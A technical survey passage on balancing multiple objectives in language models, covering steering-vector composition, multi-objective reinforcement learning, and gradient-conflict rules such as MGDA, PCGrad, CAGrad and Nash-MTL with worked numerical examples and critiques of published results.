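| Unit norm, layer 16 | 39.4, 33.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 51.0, 41.4 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 63.0, 49.7 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 55.8, 42.6 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits. Subbiah and colleagues describe the loss as at least 15%, but their figures are points on a 100-point scale. The losses are about 22% to 52% of the single-trait score.

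In many cases one trait also dominated the other. The researchers found this more often with the unit-norm methods, which can't rebalance a pair by giving its vectors different strengths. The largest gap between the averages, though, is 19 points, for the tuned mean on Llama. These averages probably understate the problem, because they come out equal if the first trait dominates in half of the pairs and the second in the other half.

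Only the unit-norm methods kept average coherence above 75, probably largely because they steer more weakly. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to twice the average length of a steering vector, so with two traits, each gets about one average vector length. That is near the bottom of the range they searched for single-trait strengths, which ran from 1 to 5.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the results on the email and summary tasks, which combined up to four vectors. Trait expression fell with each added vector under every method, and with four traits most methods scored zero or below, where a negative score means that the text goes against the preference. Meanwhile, the unit-norm methods produced more coherent text as vectors were added, because the edit became weaker. Averaging four vectors of length 1 leaves each target a quarter of the shared strength, and if the vectors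 are perpendicular, the whole edit is only half as long as a single vector would be.

The study compares carefully tuned single vectors with pairs whose strengths were not retuned, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. The first three methods are also identical whenever two traits have different best layers, which makes them harder to compare. Still, none of the five settings came close to the single-trait scores on either model, even though the preferences were compatible.

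### Requested values that fell under prompting

A target can also be starved when a model is steered by prompts instead of steering vectors. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (*VALUEFLOW*, 2026) prompted ten models to answer as a person who "strongly values" one thing and "weakly rejects" another. They scored the answers by having a judge model rank them against reference texts of known intensity.

When a prompt set targets for five values at once, with strengths of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result. Values with negative targets mostly moved toward neutral instead of reversing. Some values fell despite a positive target, as conformity could when universalism was set to +2. When two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, both had strongly negative targets, one often fell sharply while the other fell slightly or even rose.

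Kim and colleagues tested combined values with prompts, so cancellation between vectors can't be the only cause of starvation. The models may have mainly followed the strongest instruction, and the example prompts allowed at most 100 words, which leaves little room to express five values. Conformity was also among the hardest values to shift on its own. Kim and colleagues did try steering vectors on one model, Qwen3 32B, but these gave only limited control.

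### The same failure in training

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) studies starvation in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and training then updates the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each answer gets a separate reward for each objective, and these rewards are usually combined in a weighted sum.

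One study trained three small models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and rewarded accuracy, clarity and conciseness. It used ten methods for balancing these objectives on each model, which gave 30 runs. In 19 of them, one objective fell well below its peak while another improved, and accuracy was always the one that fell. The choice of model mattered more than the method, since 18 of the 19 runs were on two Qwen2.5 models. Training one of these two models for accuracy alone ended at 54% correct, compared with 36% for all three objectives with equal weights, so most of the damage came from combining the objectives.

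Their **covariance law** predicts which objectives a small training step will help. Let rₘ be the reward for objective m, s the combined score and η the size of the step. Then

change in average rₘ ≈ η · average over prompts of Cov(rₘ, s)

The covariance, Cov, is taken over the model's current answers to one prompt. It is positive if answers with a higher combined score tend to do better on objective m, and negative if they tend to do worse.

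Suppose a model gives two answers to a problem equally often. One is correct but long and unclear, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for both brevity and clarity. The other is short, clear and wrong, and scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for both brevity and clarity. With equal weights, the combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is ½ × ½ × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3), or about −0.08. Each step makes the wrong answer more likely, so accuracy falls toward zero while the combined score rises.

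This law has the same form as the condition for steering vectors, with the correlation between rewards in place of the cosine between vectors. With two objectives and weights λ₁ and λ₂, the covariance of the second reward with the weighted sum is λ₂·Var(r₂) + λ₁·Cov(r₁, r₂). If both rewards have a variance of 1, the second objective declines when their correlation ρ is negative and λ₁/λ₂ exceeds 1/|ρ|.

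In practice, the law did not reliably predict declines. It flagged one, on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Helpfulness, measured by answer length up to 150 words, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04, while compliance with instructions rose by 0.19. But the average covariance was slightly positive, so the formula predicted a tiny gain in helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a similar measure of helpfulness had a negative covariance on 29% of prompts and a slightly negative average, yet it rose from 0.39 to 0.72.

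The law missed three larger declines, all with equal weights:

- On MATH-500, accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36, with negative covariance on almost no prompts.
- On MBPP, a programming test, the share of programs that passed fell from 0.57 to 0.42, also with almost no negative covariance.
- On XSum, a summarisation task, coverage of the reference summary collapsed from 0.24 to 0.05, with negative covariance on 2% of prompts.

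Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because many small steps that each help an objective should add up to a gain. The law also assumes an ideal update that adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, but in a real model all prompts share the same weights, so an update for one prompt can change the answers to another.

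They also built a controller, COVER, that raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a chosen floor. On MATH-500, floors within the covariance's normal range made no clear difference. The best result came from a floor so high that COVER raised the weight of accuracy at every step, until it reached 74% of the total. This reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 but made the outputs somewhat less concise. The improvement probably came from giving accuracy more weight, since the controller was no longer detecting when to do so. On XSum, COVER raised the weight of coverage at every step and still didn't prevent the collapse.

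Lu and Jiang also tracked the cosines between the objectives' gradients during training on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and drifted toward zero, so a rule that acts only when gradients conflict would have had little to correct.

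## How multitask training reconciles conflicting gradients

At every step, multitask training must combine its tasks' gradients into a single change to the model's weights. The usual method adds the gradients, often after multiplying each by a fixed number. Like adding steering vectors, this can leave an objective with too little influence on the result. Since 2012, researchers have proposed rules that use the gradients' lengths and the angles between them to choose a new combination at every step.

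Let g₁ to g_K be the gradients of K scores that training should raise. (Most papers write losses that training should lower, which only flips the signs.) A small update d changes score k by about g_k · d, so it harms objective k if this dot product is negative. The main rules all produce an update of the form

d = α₁·g₁ + α₂·g₂ + … + α_K·g_K

with no negative coefficients. They differ only in how they choose the coefficients, and the dot products between the gradients are all they need for that.

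### Four rules on the same two gradients

The two arrows from the earlier example, where plain addition failed one target, can also represent gradients. The first, g₁, has length 2.8, the second, g₂, has length 1, and their cosine is −0.45, so g₁ · g₂ = −1.26. Their sum moves 2.35 in the direction of g₁ and 0.26 in the direction opposite g₂.

**MGDA**, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm that Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, picks the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

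minimise ‖Σ α_k·g_k‖, with α_k ≥ 0 and Σ α_k = 1

If we draw two gradients as arrows from the origin, their weighted averages form the line segment between the two tips. (With more gradients, the averages fill a solid shape, the convex hull.) For conflicting gradients, the shortest average meets this segment at a right angle, so it has the same positive dot product with both gradients. MGDA therefore predicts the same gain for both scores. The coefficient of g₁ is

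α₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 2.26 / 11.36 ≈ 0.20

and α₂ is 0.80. The update moves 0.20 along g₁ and 0.55 along g₂. Neither objective loses, but the smaller gradient gets most of the movement, because score 1 rises 2.8 times as fast per unit of distance and needs less of it for an equal gain. This is awkward in practice. A gradient is often small because its objective is already close to its best value, and MGDA then concentrates on the objective that least needs help.

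**PCGrad**, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds the gradients as usual unless two of them conflict. If they do, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁' = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²)·g₂

The formula for g₂' is the same with the two gradients swapped. In the example, g₁' = g₁ + 1.26·g₂ and g₂' = g₂ + 0.16·g₁. Each adjusted gradient is perpendicular to the other original gradient, so all movement along g₁ comes from g₁' and all movement along g₂ comes from g₂'. Along each original gradient, the summed update moves 1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80 times as far as that gradient would alone, which is 2.23 along g₁ and 0.80 along g₂.

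MGDA's step is much shorter than PCGrad's. Scaled to the same length, it moves 0.80 along g₁ and 2.23 along g₂, which are PCGrad's two numbers in reverse. The numbers swap for any two conflicting gradients, because PCGrad's movement along each gradient is proportional to that gradient's length, while MGDA's is inversely proportional to it.

**CAGrad**, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays near the average gradient g₀. Within a ball around g₀, it picks the update whose worst predicted gain is largest:

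maximise the smallest g_k · d, with ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c·‖g₀‖

With c = 0, CAGrad's update is the plain average of the gradients, and as c grows very large, it turns toward MGDA's direction. The average of our two gradients moves 1.18 along g₁ and −0.13 along g₂. At c = 0.5, CAGrad shifts this average as far in the direction of g₂ as c allows, so the update moves 0.89 along g₁ and 0.50 along g₂. If c is below about 0.10, every update CAGrad can choose still harms the second objective.

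**Nash-MTL**, which Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the update d as the outcome of a bargaining game in which each objective's payoff is its predicted gain, g_k · d. Among updates of a fixed length, it chooses the one that maximises the product of the payoffs, which is John Nash's solution to such games. At the maximum, α_k·(g_k · d) is the same for every objective, so an objective that gains little gets a large coefficient α_k. Multiplying one score by 10 multiplies the product by 10 but doesn't change which update maximises it, so the lengths of the gradients don't affect the result. With two gradients, the update bisects the angle between them.

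| Rule | Movement along g₁ | Movement along g₂ | Both, if the step had length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.35 | −0.26 | 0.93, −0.10 |
| PCGrad | 2.23 | 0.80 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.66, 0.37 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| MGDA | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.26, 0.74 |

All four rules remove the harm to the second objective, but they divide the gains very differently. The right division depends on whether a long gradient means that an objective matters more, is further from its best value, or is only measured in smaller units, and we can't tell which from the geometry.

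### Three or more objectives

With two objectives, PCGrad never produces an update that harms either. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* that this guarantee fails with three objectives, because PCGrad handles conflicts one pair at a time.

For example, suppose three objectives have gradients g₁ = (0, −4, 4), g₂ = (1, 0, 0) and g₃ = (−1, 1, 0). g₃ conflicts with both others, while g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. An update (x, y, z) harms no objective if z ≥ y ≥ x ≥ 0, and (1, 2, 3) improves all three.

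Suppose PCGrad compares g₁ with g₂ and then with g₃. It finds no conflict with g₂, but removing the conflict with g₃ turns g₁ into (−2, −2, 4), which has a dot product of −2 with g₂. PCGrad doesn't recheck g₂, so this new conflict remains. If it handles every gradient in the order 1, 2, 3, the summed update is (−1.5, −1, 4.5), which lowers score 2. In the order 3, 2, 1, the update is (0.5, −1.25, 4.75), which lowers score 3 instead. PCGrad picks the order at random, so which score falls depends on chance.

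**UPGrad**, from Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, deals with all the conflicts at once. The updates that harm no objective form a region called the dual cone:

all d with g_k · d ≥ 0 for every k

UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest point in this region and averages the results. An average of harmless updates is also harmless, whatever the number of objectives. In the example, the three nearest points are (0, 0, 4), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Their average is about (0.11, 0.28, 1.61), which raises all three scores. If no gradients conflict, UPGrad returns the plain average of the gradients. With two objectives, it returns half of PCGrad's summed update.

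GradOPS, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, takes each gradient that conflicts with any other and removes its components along all the others. In this example it produces the same three vectors. In general it removes more than UPGrad, including the parts of a gradient that would have helped other objectives. If a conflicting gradient is a linear combination of the others, GradOPS removes it entirely.

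### Where the rules stop

A setting of the model's weights is Pareto-stationary if, to a first approximation, no direction raises every score at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, as when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The length of MGDA's update measures how far a setting is from being Pareto-stationary, and MGDA stops when that length reaches zero.

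Every Pareto-optimal setting is Pareto-stationary. The reverse holds if all the losses are strictly convex (bowl-shaped), but neural network losses aren't. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) proves that, when the losses are smooth, training approaches Pareto stationarity if each update is a weighted average of the gradients and harms no objective. The remaining distance then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, which is in general the best possible rate even for a single objective. The proof explains why several rules with different motivations all converge.

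However, convergence to a Pareto-stationary point is a weak guarantee. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) gives an example with two coordinates. One loss is the squared distance from the point (0, 1). The other is a steep valley with its minimum along the circle of radius 1. The point (0, 1) lies on that circle, so it minimizes both losses. But the second loss has zero gradient everywhere on the circle, so every point on it is Pareto-stationary. MGDA gave nearly all its weight to the loss that was already near its minimum, and it stalled near the circle. An equal-weight sum reached the shared optimum in 1,201 steps, and a version of MGDA that first scales both gradients to length 1 reached it in 319.

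Liu and colleagues note that MGDA and PCGrad stop at the first Pareto-stationary setting they reach, so the result depends on where training started. CAGrad with c below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss. This makes its endpoint more predictable, but ordinary training on the average loss also converges to such a point, so any advantage of CAGrad must come from the path it takes there. In Liu and colleagues' toy problem, ordinary training got stuck from two of five starting points, bouncing between the walls of a steep valley, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad did not get stuck from any of the five.

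### Comparisons with a tuned weighted sum

These rules take more computation because they need a separate gradient for every objective, while a weighted sum needs only one gradient for the total. In 2022 and 2023, three large comparisons tested whether the extra computation was worthwhile, mostly on image and translation tasks.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which amounts to varying its weight, to find the best trade-offs between the two languages that a weighted sum can reach. They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, tuning the learning rate for each. When they paired French with Chinese or German, every method reached one of the same trade-offs as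 the weighted sum. The coefficients that the methods gave the two tasks barely changed during most runs, so each method was in effect a weighted sum with fixed weights that the researchers had not chosen.

The results were worse for the rules with Romanian, which had 610,000 training examples compared with 41 million for French. A weighted sum with weights near 0.3 and 0.7 had the best test results in both languages, while the rules settled close to equal weights and did significantly worse.

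Computing separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues got better results in both languages with the same computing time by making the model four times as deep and training it with a weighted sum.

They also showed that a new method can easily appear to win. Researchers often try only three learning rates and keep the best result. That result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of the three rates as it did across random seeds with the same settings. Error bars based only on repeated runs therefore make small gains look more reliable than they are.

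Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task's loss a weight of 1 and tuned standard safeguards against overfitting, such as early stopping. No specialised method consistently beat this plain sum in supervised or reinforcement learning. They argue that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Xin and colleagues disagree with this explanation and argue that the methods pick different points on the same trade-off curve, and that earlier papers tuned the weighted sum too little.

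Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tested the idea behind PCGrad by counting how often gradients conflicted during training. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, models whose gradients conflicted often early in training tended to perform poorly. Later in training, the frequency of conflict was a poor guide to performance. Conflicts became more common toward the end while the loss kept falling, and they did no visible harm to the final model. How often gradients conflicted depended strongly on the learning rate and hardly at all on model size, although model size did affect how much the tasks interfered with one another. PCGrad was originally justified by the narrower claim that conflict slows training badly when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the combined loss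 curves sharply, so a count of conflicts alone may be the wrong measure.

Royer and colleagues also compared final accuracy. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles from photographs to quick drawings, a small network averaged 48.0% with tuned weights, 46.8% with equal weights, and 42.8% with either CAGrad or PCGrad. They caution that CAGrad and PCGrad weren't designed for cases where one task covers several kinds of image. On CelebA, with the attributes grouped into eight tasks, all four methods scored between 91.2% and 91.3%.

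Tuning the weights also takes extra compute. Royer and colleagues trained 12 models in parallel for their search on DomainNet, and the number of possible weightings grows exponentially with the number of tasks. A conflict rule needs only one run, although a slower one. But the equal-weight sum also needs only one run, and it did better than CAGrad and PCGrad on DomainNet and about as well as they did on CelebA.

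Conflict rules have a better record in networks that solve the equations of physics. In *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients*, Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026) divided a region of space into parts, trained a network on each, and penalised violations of the equation, errors at the boundary and mismatches where the parts meet. Ordinary PCGrad deteriorated in three dimensions with many overlapping parts, but a normalised version had the lowest error on every problem they tried. The true solution satisfies all of these penalties at once, so their gradients can conflict during training even though they share an optimum. In translation, the two languages compete for the capacity of one model, and no update rule can remove that competition. This difference may explain much of the disagreement in the literature.

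### Trade-offs that no weighted sum can reach

A theorem partly justifies the use of weighted sums. Any setting that minimises a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and if the losses are convex, every point on the Pareto front minimises the sum for some choice of weights. Without convexity, some points on the front may not minimise it for any choice of weights.

Suppose only three models are available, with losses on two tasks of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third model is Pareto-optimal, since each of the others is worse on one task. With weights λ and 1 − λ, the three weighted sums are 1 − λ, λ and 0.6. One of the first two sums is always 0.5 or less, so minimizing the weighted sum never selects the third model. The same is true of any point on a non-convex part of the Pareto front.

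In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that such dents in the Pareto front are common even in two-layer linear networks whose middle layer has fewer units than there are tasks, so the tasks must share its units. They derived the exact condition under which weighted sums reach the whole front in two cases, when the middle layer has one unit and when it has one fewer than the number of tasks. Few sets of tasks meet this condition. If the tasks are random, the probability of meeting it with a one-unit layer shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

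They tested this on data from a robot arm, using models with a one-unit middle layer to predict three forces. They trained 100,000 models, each with a random weighting of the three tasks. The results clustered at the corners and along some edges of the front, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest, and left much of the centre empty. MGDA and MGDA-UB, a variant that needs less compute, found balanced solutions in that centre.

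This advantage is limited. Each of the two methods found one point and offers no control over which one. The theory covers linear networks, where the trade-off disappears if the middle layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks. Any positive weights then find the single best setting. Hu, Xian and colleagues don't dispute the translation results, but they argue that no theory explains why weighted sums do so well on real networks, since the convexity theorem doesn't apply to those networks.

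They also propose fixing weighted sums by choosing between two trained models at random for each input. In the three-model example, choosing between the first two with equal probability gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both tasks than the balanced model. Whether this is acceptable depends on the tasks. If one model is only helpful and the other is only harmless, random choice balances the two qualities on average, but each answer still has only one of them.

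The argument about dents also gives little reason to prefer CAGrad to ordinary training. With c below 1, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary training does. Points inside a dent can be stationary for some weighted sum of the losses without minimising it, and training tends to move away from such points.

### Conflict rules in language-model alignment

Between 2025 and 2026, three groups adapted these rules to train language models for helpfulness, harmlessness and similar goals. All three reported gains, but they compared their methods against baselines of different strength.

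*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces **GAPO**, which corrects MGDA's bias toward the smaller gradient. It divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p, then applies MGDA to the rescaled gradients. For two conflicting gradients, the update bisects the angle between them when p = 1, as in Nash-MTL, and points in the same direction as PCGrad's update when p = 2.

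They trained Mistral 7B, an open model, by reinforcement learning with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. To save memory, they computed the coefficients from the gradients of the last layer only. These are the average rewards on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for training:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
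| Trained for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Trained for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF (helpfulness, with a limit on harm) | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| Fast RL (weighted sum with changing weights) | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

GAPO beat the other combined methods on both rewards. Rescaling clearly helped, since both versions of GAPO did better than MGDA, which barely differed from Fast RL. But these scores came from the same reward models used in training, so part of the gain could be due to learning their quirks. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful replies. GAPO with p = 1 beat Safe RLHF there too, and was well ahead of GAPO with p = 2.

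The table doesn't include a weighted sum with fixed weights. Li and colleagues compared one with P-GAPO, a second method that lets the user set priorities. P-GAPO did better in most cases when the priorities were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO scales both gradients to length 1 and takes their weighted sum without correcting for conflicts, so this comparison shows the value of equalising lengths. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, one gradient is four times as strong as the other, and at a cosine of −0.45 the low-priority objective would reverse, as it does in plain addition.

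**MGDA-Decoupled**, from Vári-Kakas and colleagues, divides each objective's gradient by its current loss, computes MGDA's coefficients from the scaled gradients, and applies those coefficients to the original gradients. An objective with a high loss and a small gradient gets a large coefficient because it is probably still far from its optimum. In the toy problem with the circular valley, MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, the fewest of any method tested.

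With this scaling, MGDA's guarantee no longer holds, because coefficients that are harmless for the scaled gradients can be harmful for the original ones. Suppose our gradients of length 2.8 and 1 belong to objectives with losses of 2.8 and 1. After scaling, both have length 1, so each gets a coefficient of 0.5. Applying these coefficients to the original gradients gives half of their plain sum, which worsens the second objective by 0.13.

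Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained language models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the best available answer to the same prompt, and the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. MGDA-Decoupled raised the overall quality score above the starting model's by 2.3 points on Gemma 2 2B and 4.7 points on Qwen2.5 0.5B. It was the only method with a statistically significant overall gain on Gemma. All the methods improved significantly on Qwen, where MGDA with gradients scaled to length 1 gained 4.1 points.

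The advantage over an equal-weight sum was much smaller, between 0.3 and 1.4 points on each objective across the two models. Nobody tuned that sum's weights, so the study can't show that the method beats a tuned sum. Vári-Kakas and colleagues call the gains over the starting models relatively small and point out that the objectives overlap. Honesty and truthfulness often favour the same answer, which leaves few conflicts to resolve. In Lu and Jiang's alignment runs, the objectives' gradients were mostly perpendicular or in mild agreement, which suggests that it is common to have few conflicts.

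*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces **RACO**, a version of CAGrad that lets users prioritize objectives. RACO starts from the user's weighted sum of gradients instead of the average. CAGrad's correction can then lean too far toward the low-priority objective, so RACO caps each coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad would use coefficients of 0.4 and 0.6, RACO uses 0.4 and 0.2. It then rescales the correction to its usual length, which undoes the cap when CAGrad puts the whole correction on one objective.

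RACO's main baseline is the most demanding of the three, a weighted sum of DPO losses trained at five different weightings to trace a front. The objectives also conflict more. In one experiment, models learned to summarise Reddit posts both well and briefly, but in 60% of the training pairs the better summary was the longer one. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the trained models preferred the right summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. On Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, RACO's front was outside that of the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved quality on Llama, but only RACO also improved brevity. RACO also had the advantage on generated text in a second experiment, where separate models scored the summaries for quality and faithfulness to the post.

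The results on safety are less clear. Chen and colleagues trained four models for helpfulness and harmlessness, at five weightings each. At three of those weightings, they had GPT-5.1 compare RACO's answers with those of the weighted-sum models. Across these 12 cases, RACO won 48% to 70% of the comparisons, averaging 57%, and won less than half in two cases. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts, which would give each a margin of error of about 11 points, so only three of the 12 differ clearly from an even split. The researchers also told GPT-5.1 to put harmlessness first, which may count against a method that gives up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness.

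Chen and colleagues also tuned c, a setting the weighted sum doesn't have, for each type of model, from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models. They prove that RACO converges to a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, where ordinary training on that loss would also stop. Its better fronts must therefore come from the path it takes, either because it reaches a better stationary point or because it has made more balanced progress by the time training ends.

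## Using the gradient rules on activations

A conflict rule takes a set of gradients and returns a direction, whether the gradients are with respect to a model's weights or one of its activations. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad could therefore be used to steer activations while a language model generates text. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tried this, though researchers have used the rules to train language models' weights and have separately steered activations along the gradients of several targets. We can still use the mathematics and the experiments on each part to work out where combining them could help.

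### The procedure for one token

Suppose we want to steer toward K targets at one layer. For each token:

1. Compute a score for each target with a probe or a small reward model that takes the activation h as input.
2. Take the gradient of each score with respect to h. Each gradient has as many numbers as h.
3. Divide each gradient by its length.
4. Give the gradients to a conflict rule, which returns one direction.
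5. Add a step of limited length in that direction to h, for example a tenth of the length of h.
6. Rescale the result to the original length of h.

The model then computes its remaining layers and picks a token, and the procedure repeats for the next token. The procedure can also take several steps per token.

Step 3 matters because separately trained probes can have gradients of very different lengths. Menon and colleagues prove that when two gradients conflict, the ratio of the two scores' predicted gains under PCGrad is the square of the ratio of the gradients' lengths. If the lengths are 2.8 and 1, the first score's predicted gain is 7.8 times the second's.

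But with only two targets, we could normalise the gradients and add them instead of using a rule. The sum of two gradients of length 1 bisects the angle between them, and MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL all return that same direction.

With three targets, the choice of rule can determine whether one of them gets worse. Suppose the three gradients have unit length, the second and third are perpendicular, and the first has a cosine of −0.6 with each of them. A step of length 1 along the plain sum moves 0.52 along the second and third gradients but −0.26 along the first, so the first target gets worse. An equally long step along MGDA's direction moves 0.23 along each gradient, so all three targets improve.

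Step 6 restores the activation's original length, which addition changes. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites a report that large steering strengths can collapse the normal structure of a model's activations. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) chooses the new direction first and then restores the original length. But rescaling also cancels any part of the step that lay along h, and what remains may harm a target that the full step would have helped. A careful version would remove the part along h from every gradient before step 3.

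### Cost

In Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient for one activation has 4,096 numbers, about two million times fewer than the gradient for all the weights. Comparing a few activation gradients takes almost no time, so most of the added computation comes from the scorers.

The networks that supply the gradients can be small. A classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 1.1 million weights, and taking three gradients through it adds less than 0.1% to the arithmetic for one token of an 8-billion-weight model. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) uses a larger scorer, with two hidden layers of 4,096 units and about 34 million weights. One gradient through this scorer adds about 0.8%, but 30 steps per token would add roughly 25%. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which also follows a gradient at inference time, usually takes a single step to save computation.

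Training the scorers can take far more resources. RE-Control, an earlier method that follows the gradient of a learned value function, needed 349,000 prompts to train that function, according to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025). The saving at inference also disappears if the score depends on the model's output, because each gradient then has to pass back through all the later layers.

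Sener and Koltun (2018) already used gradients at a representation to settle conflicts between tasks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, where the aim was to reduce the computation MGDA needs in training. Their networks have a shared part, which turns an image into a representation, and a separate output part for each task. Their variant, MGDA-UB, avoids a separate backward pass through the shared part for every task. It computes each task's gradient only as far back as the representation, chooses MGDA's coefficients there, and sends one combined gradient back through the shared part. With 40 tasks, this cut training time from 429.9 hours to 16.1 and slightly reduced the average error, from 8.33% to 8.25%.

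"Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization" states a theorem that, if the matrix linking weights to representations has full rank, the MGDA-UB weight update improves every task unless the weights are already Pareto-stationary. Full rank doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose the representation is (θ₁, θ₂ − θ₁) for two weights θ₁ and θ₂, and two scores have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1) with respect to it. MGDA-UB averages them to (0, 1), which would raise both scores if we could move the representation directly. But with respect to the weights, the gradients are (2, 1) and (−4, 1). Their average is (−1, 1), which has a dot product of −1 with the first, so the update lowers the first score.

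Steering avoids this problem because it moves the representation directly. In that respect, the rules fit activations better than they fit the training method that inspired the idea.

### Fixed vectors leave the rule little to decide

Most steering uses fixed vectors, and for these a conflict rule can't produce anything new. Suppose the score for target k is v_k · h, so its gradient is v_k at every activation. The main conflict rules all add the gradients with non-negative coefficients, α₁ to α_K, which depend only on the gradients' dot products. Here those products are the same for every token of every prompt, so the coefficients are too. The edit with step size η is therefore

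h' = h + ηα₁·v₁ + ηα₂·v₂ + … + ηα_K·v_K

This is plain addition with strengths ηα_k. Repeating the step only makes the strengths larger, and restoring the norm afterwards only changes the length of the result. (There are two small exceptions. PCGrad's random order can vary the coefficients when there are three or more targets, and removing the part along h from each gradient makes them depend on the vectors' overlap with h.)

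Someone who tunes the strengths can find the same edit as the rule, and can also compare the text that each setting produces. The rule uses only angles and lengths, which predict side effects poorly, but it needs no search. A full search over ten possible strengths for each of four targets would have to test 10,000 settings.

A rule can do more if the gradients change with the activation, and there is evidence that useful steering directions change in this way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted activations into clusters and computed a steering vector for each, and these vectors differed substantially from the one computed from all the activations together. With a nonlinear scorer, two targets might conflict at one token and agree at the next, and a rule could adjust the gradients only where they conflict. However, a plain average of the same gradients also changes from token to token, so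 a fair test would compare the rule with that average.

Even a linear probe can give edits that vary by token if its score is a log-probability. If the probe has weight vector w and assigns probability p to the target, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)·w, so its direction is fixed but its length depends on p. A token with p = 0.95 gets a push of 0.05·w, while one with p = 0.05 gets 0.95·w. Making the push smaller when p is high is sensible because steering can do harm where a target is already met.

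Dividing each gradient by its length in step 3 discards this information. Vári-Kakas and colleagues make the same objection to normalising gradients in training, because it treats finished and unfinished objectives alike. But MGDA does worse with unnormalised gradients, because it is biased toward small ones. It may be better to put all the probes on a common scale once, before deployment, and then let the gradient lengths vary.

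### Opposed gradients

If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, MGDA and PCGrad both return a zero update, whatever the gradients' lengths. Stopping there is reasonable in training, but in steering it can happen at the first step, in which case the model writes its ordinary answer even though the user asked for two changes.

Exact opposition should be rare. Some direction raises every score if no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost always true of a handful of vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Scores that must sum to a constant are an exception. If a classifier divides a total probability of 1 among six tones, the six gradients sum to zero, so using MGDA to raise all six probabilities would leave every activation unchanged.

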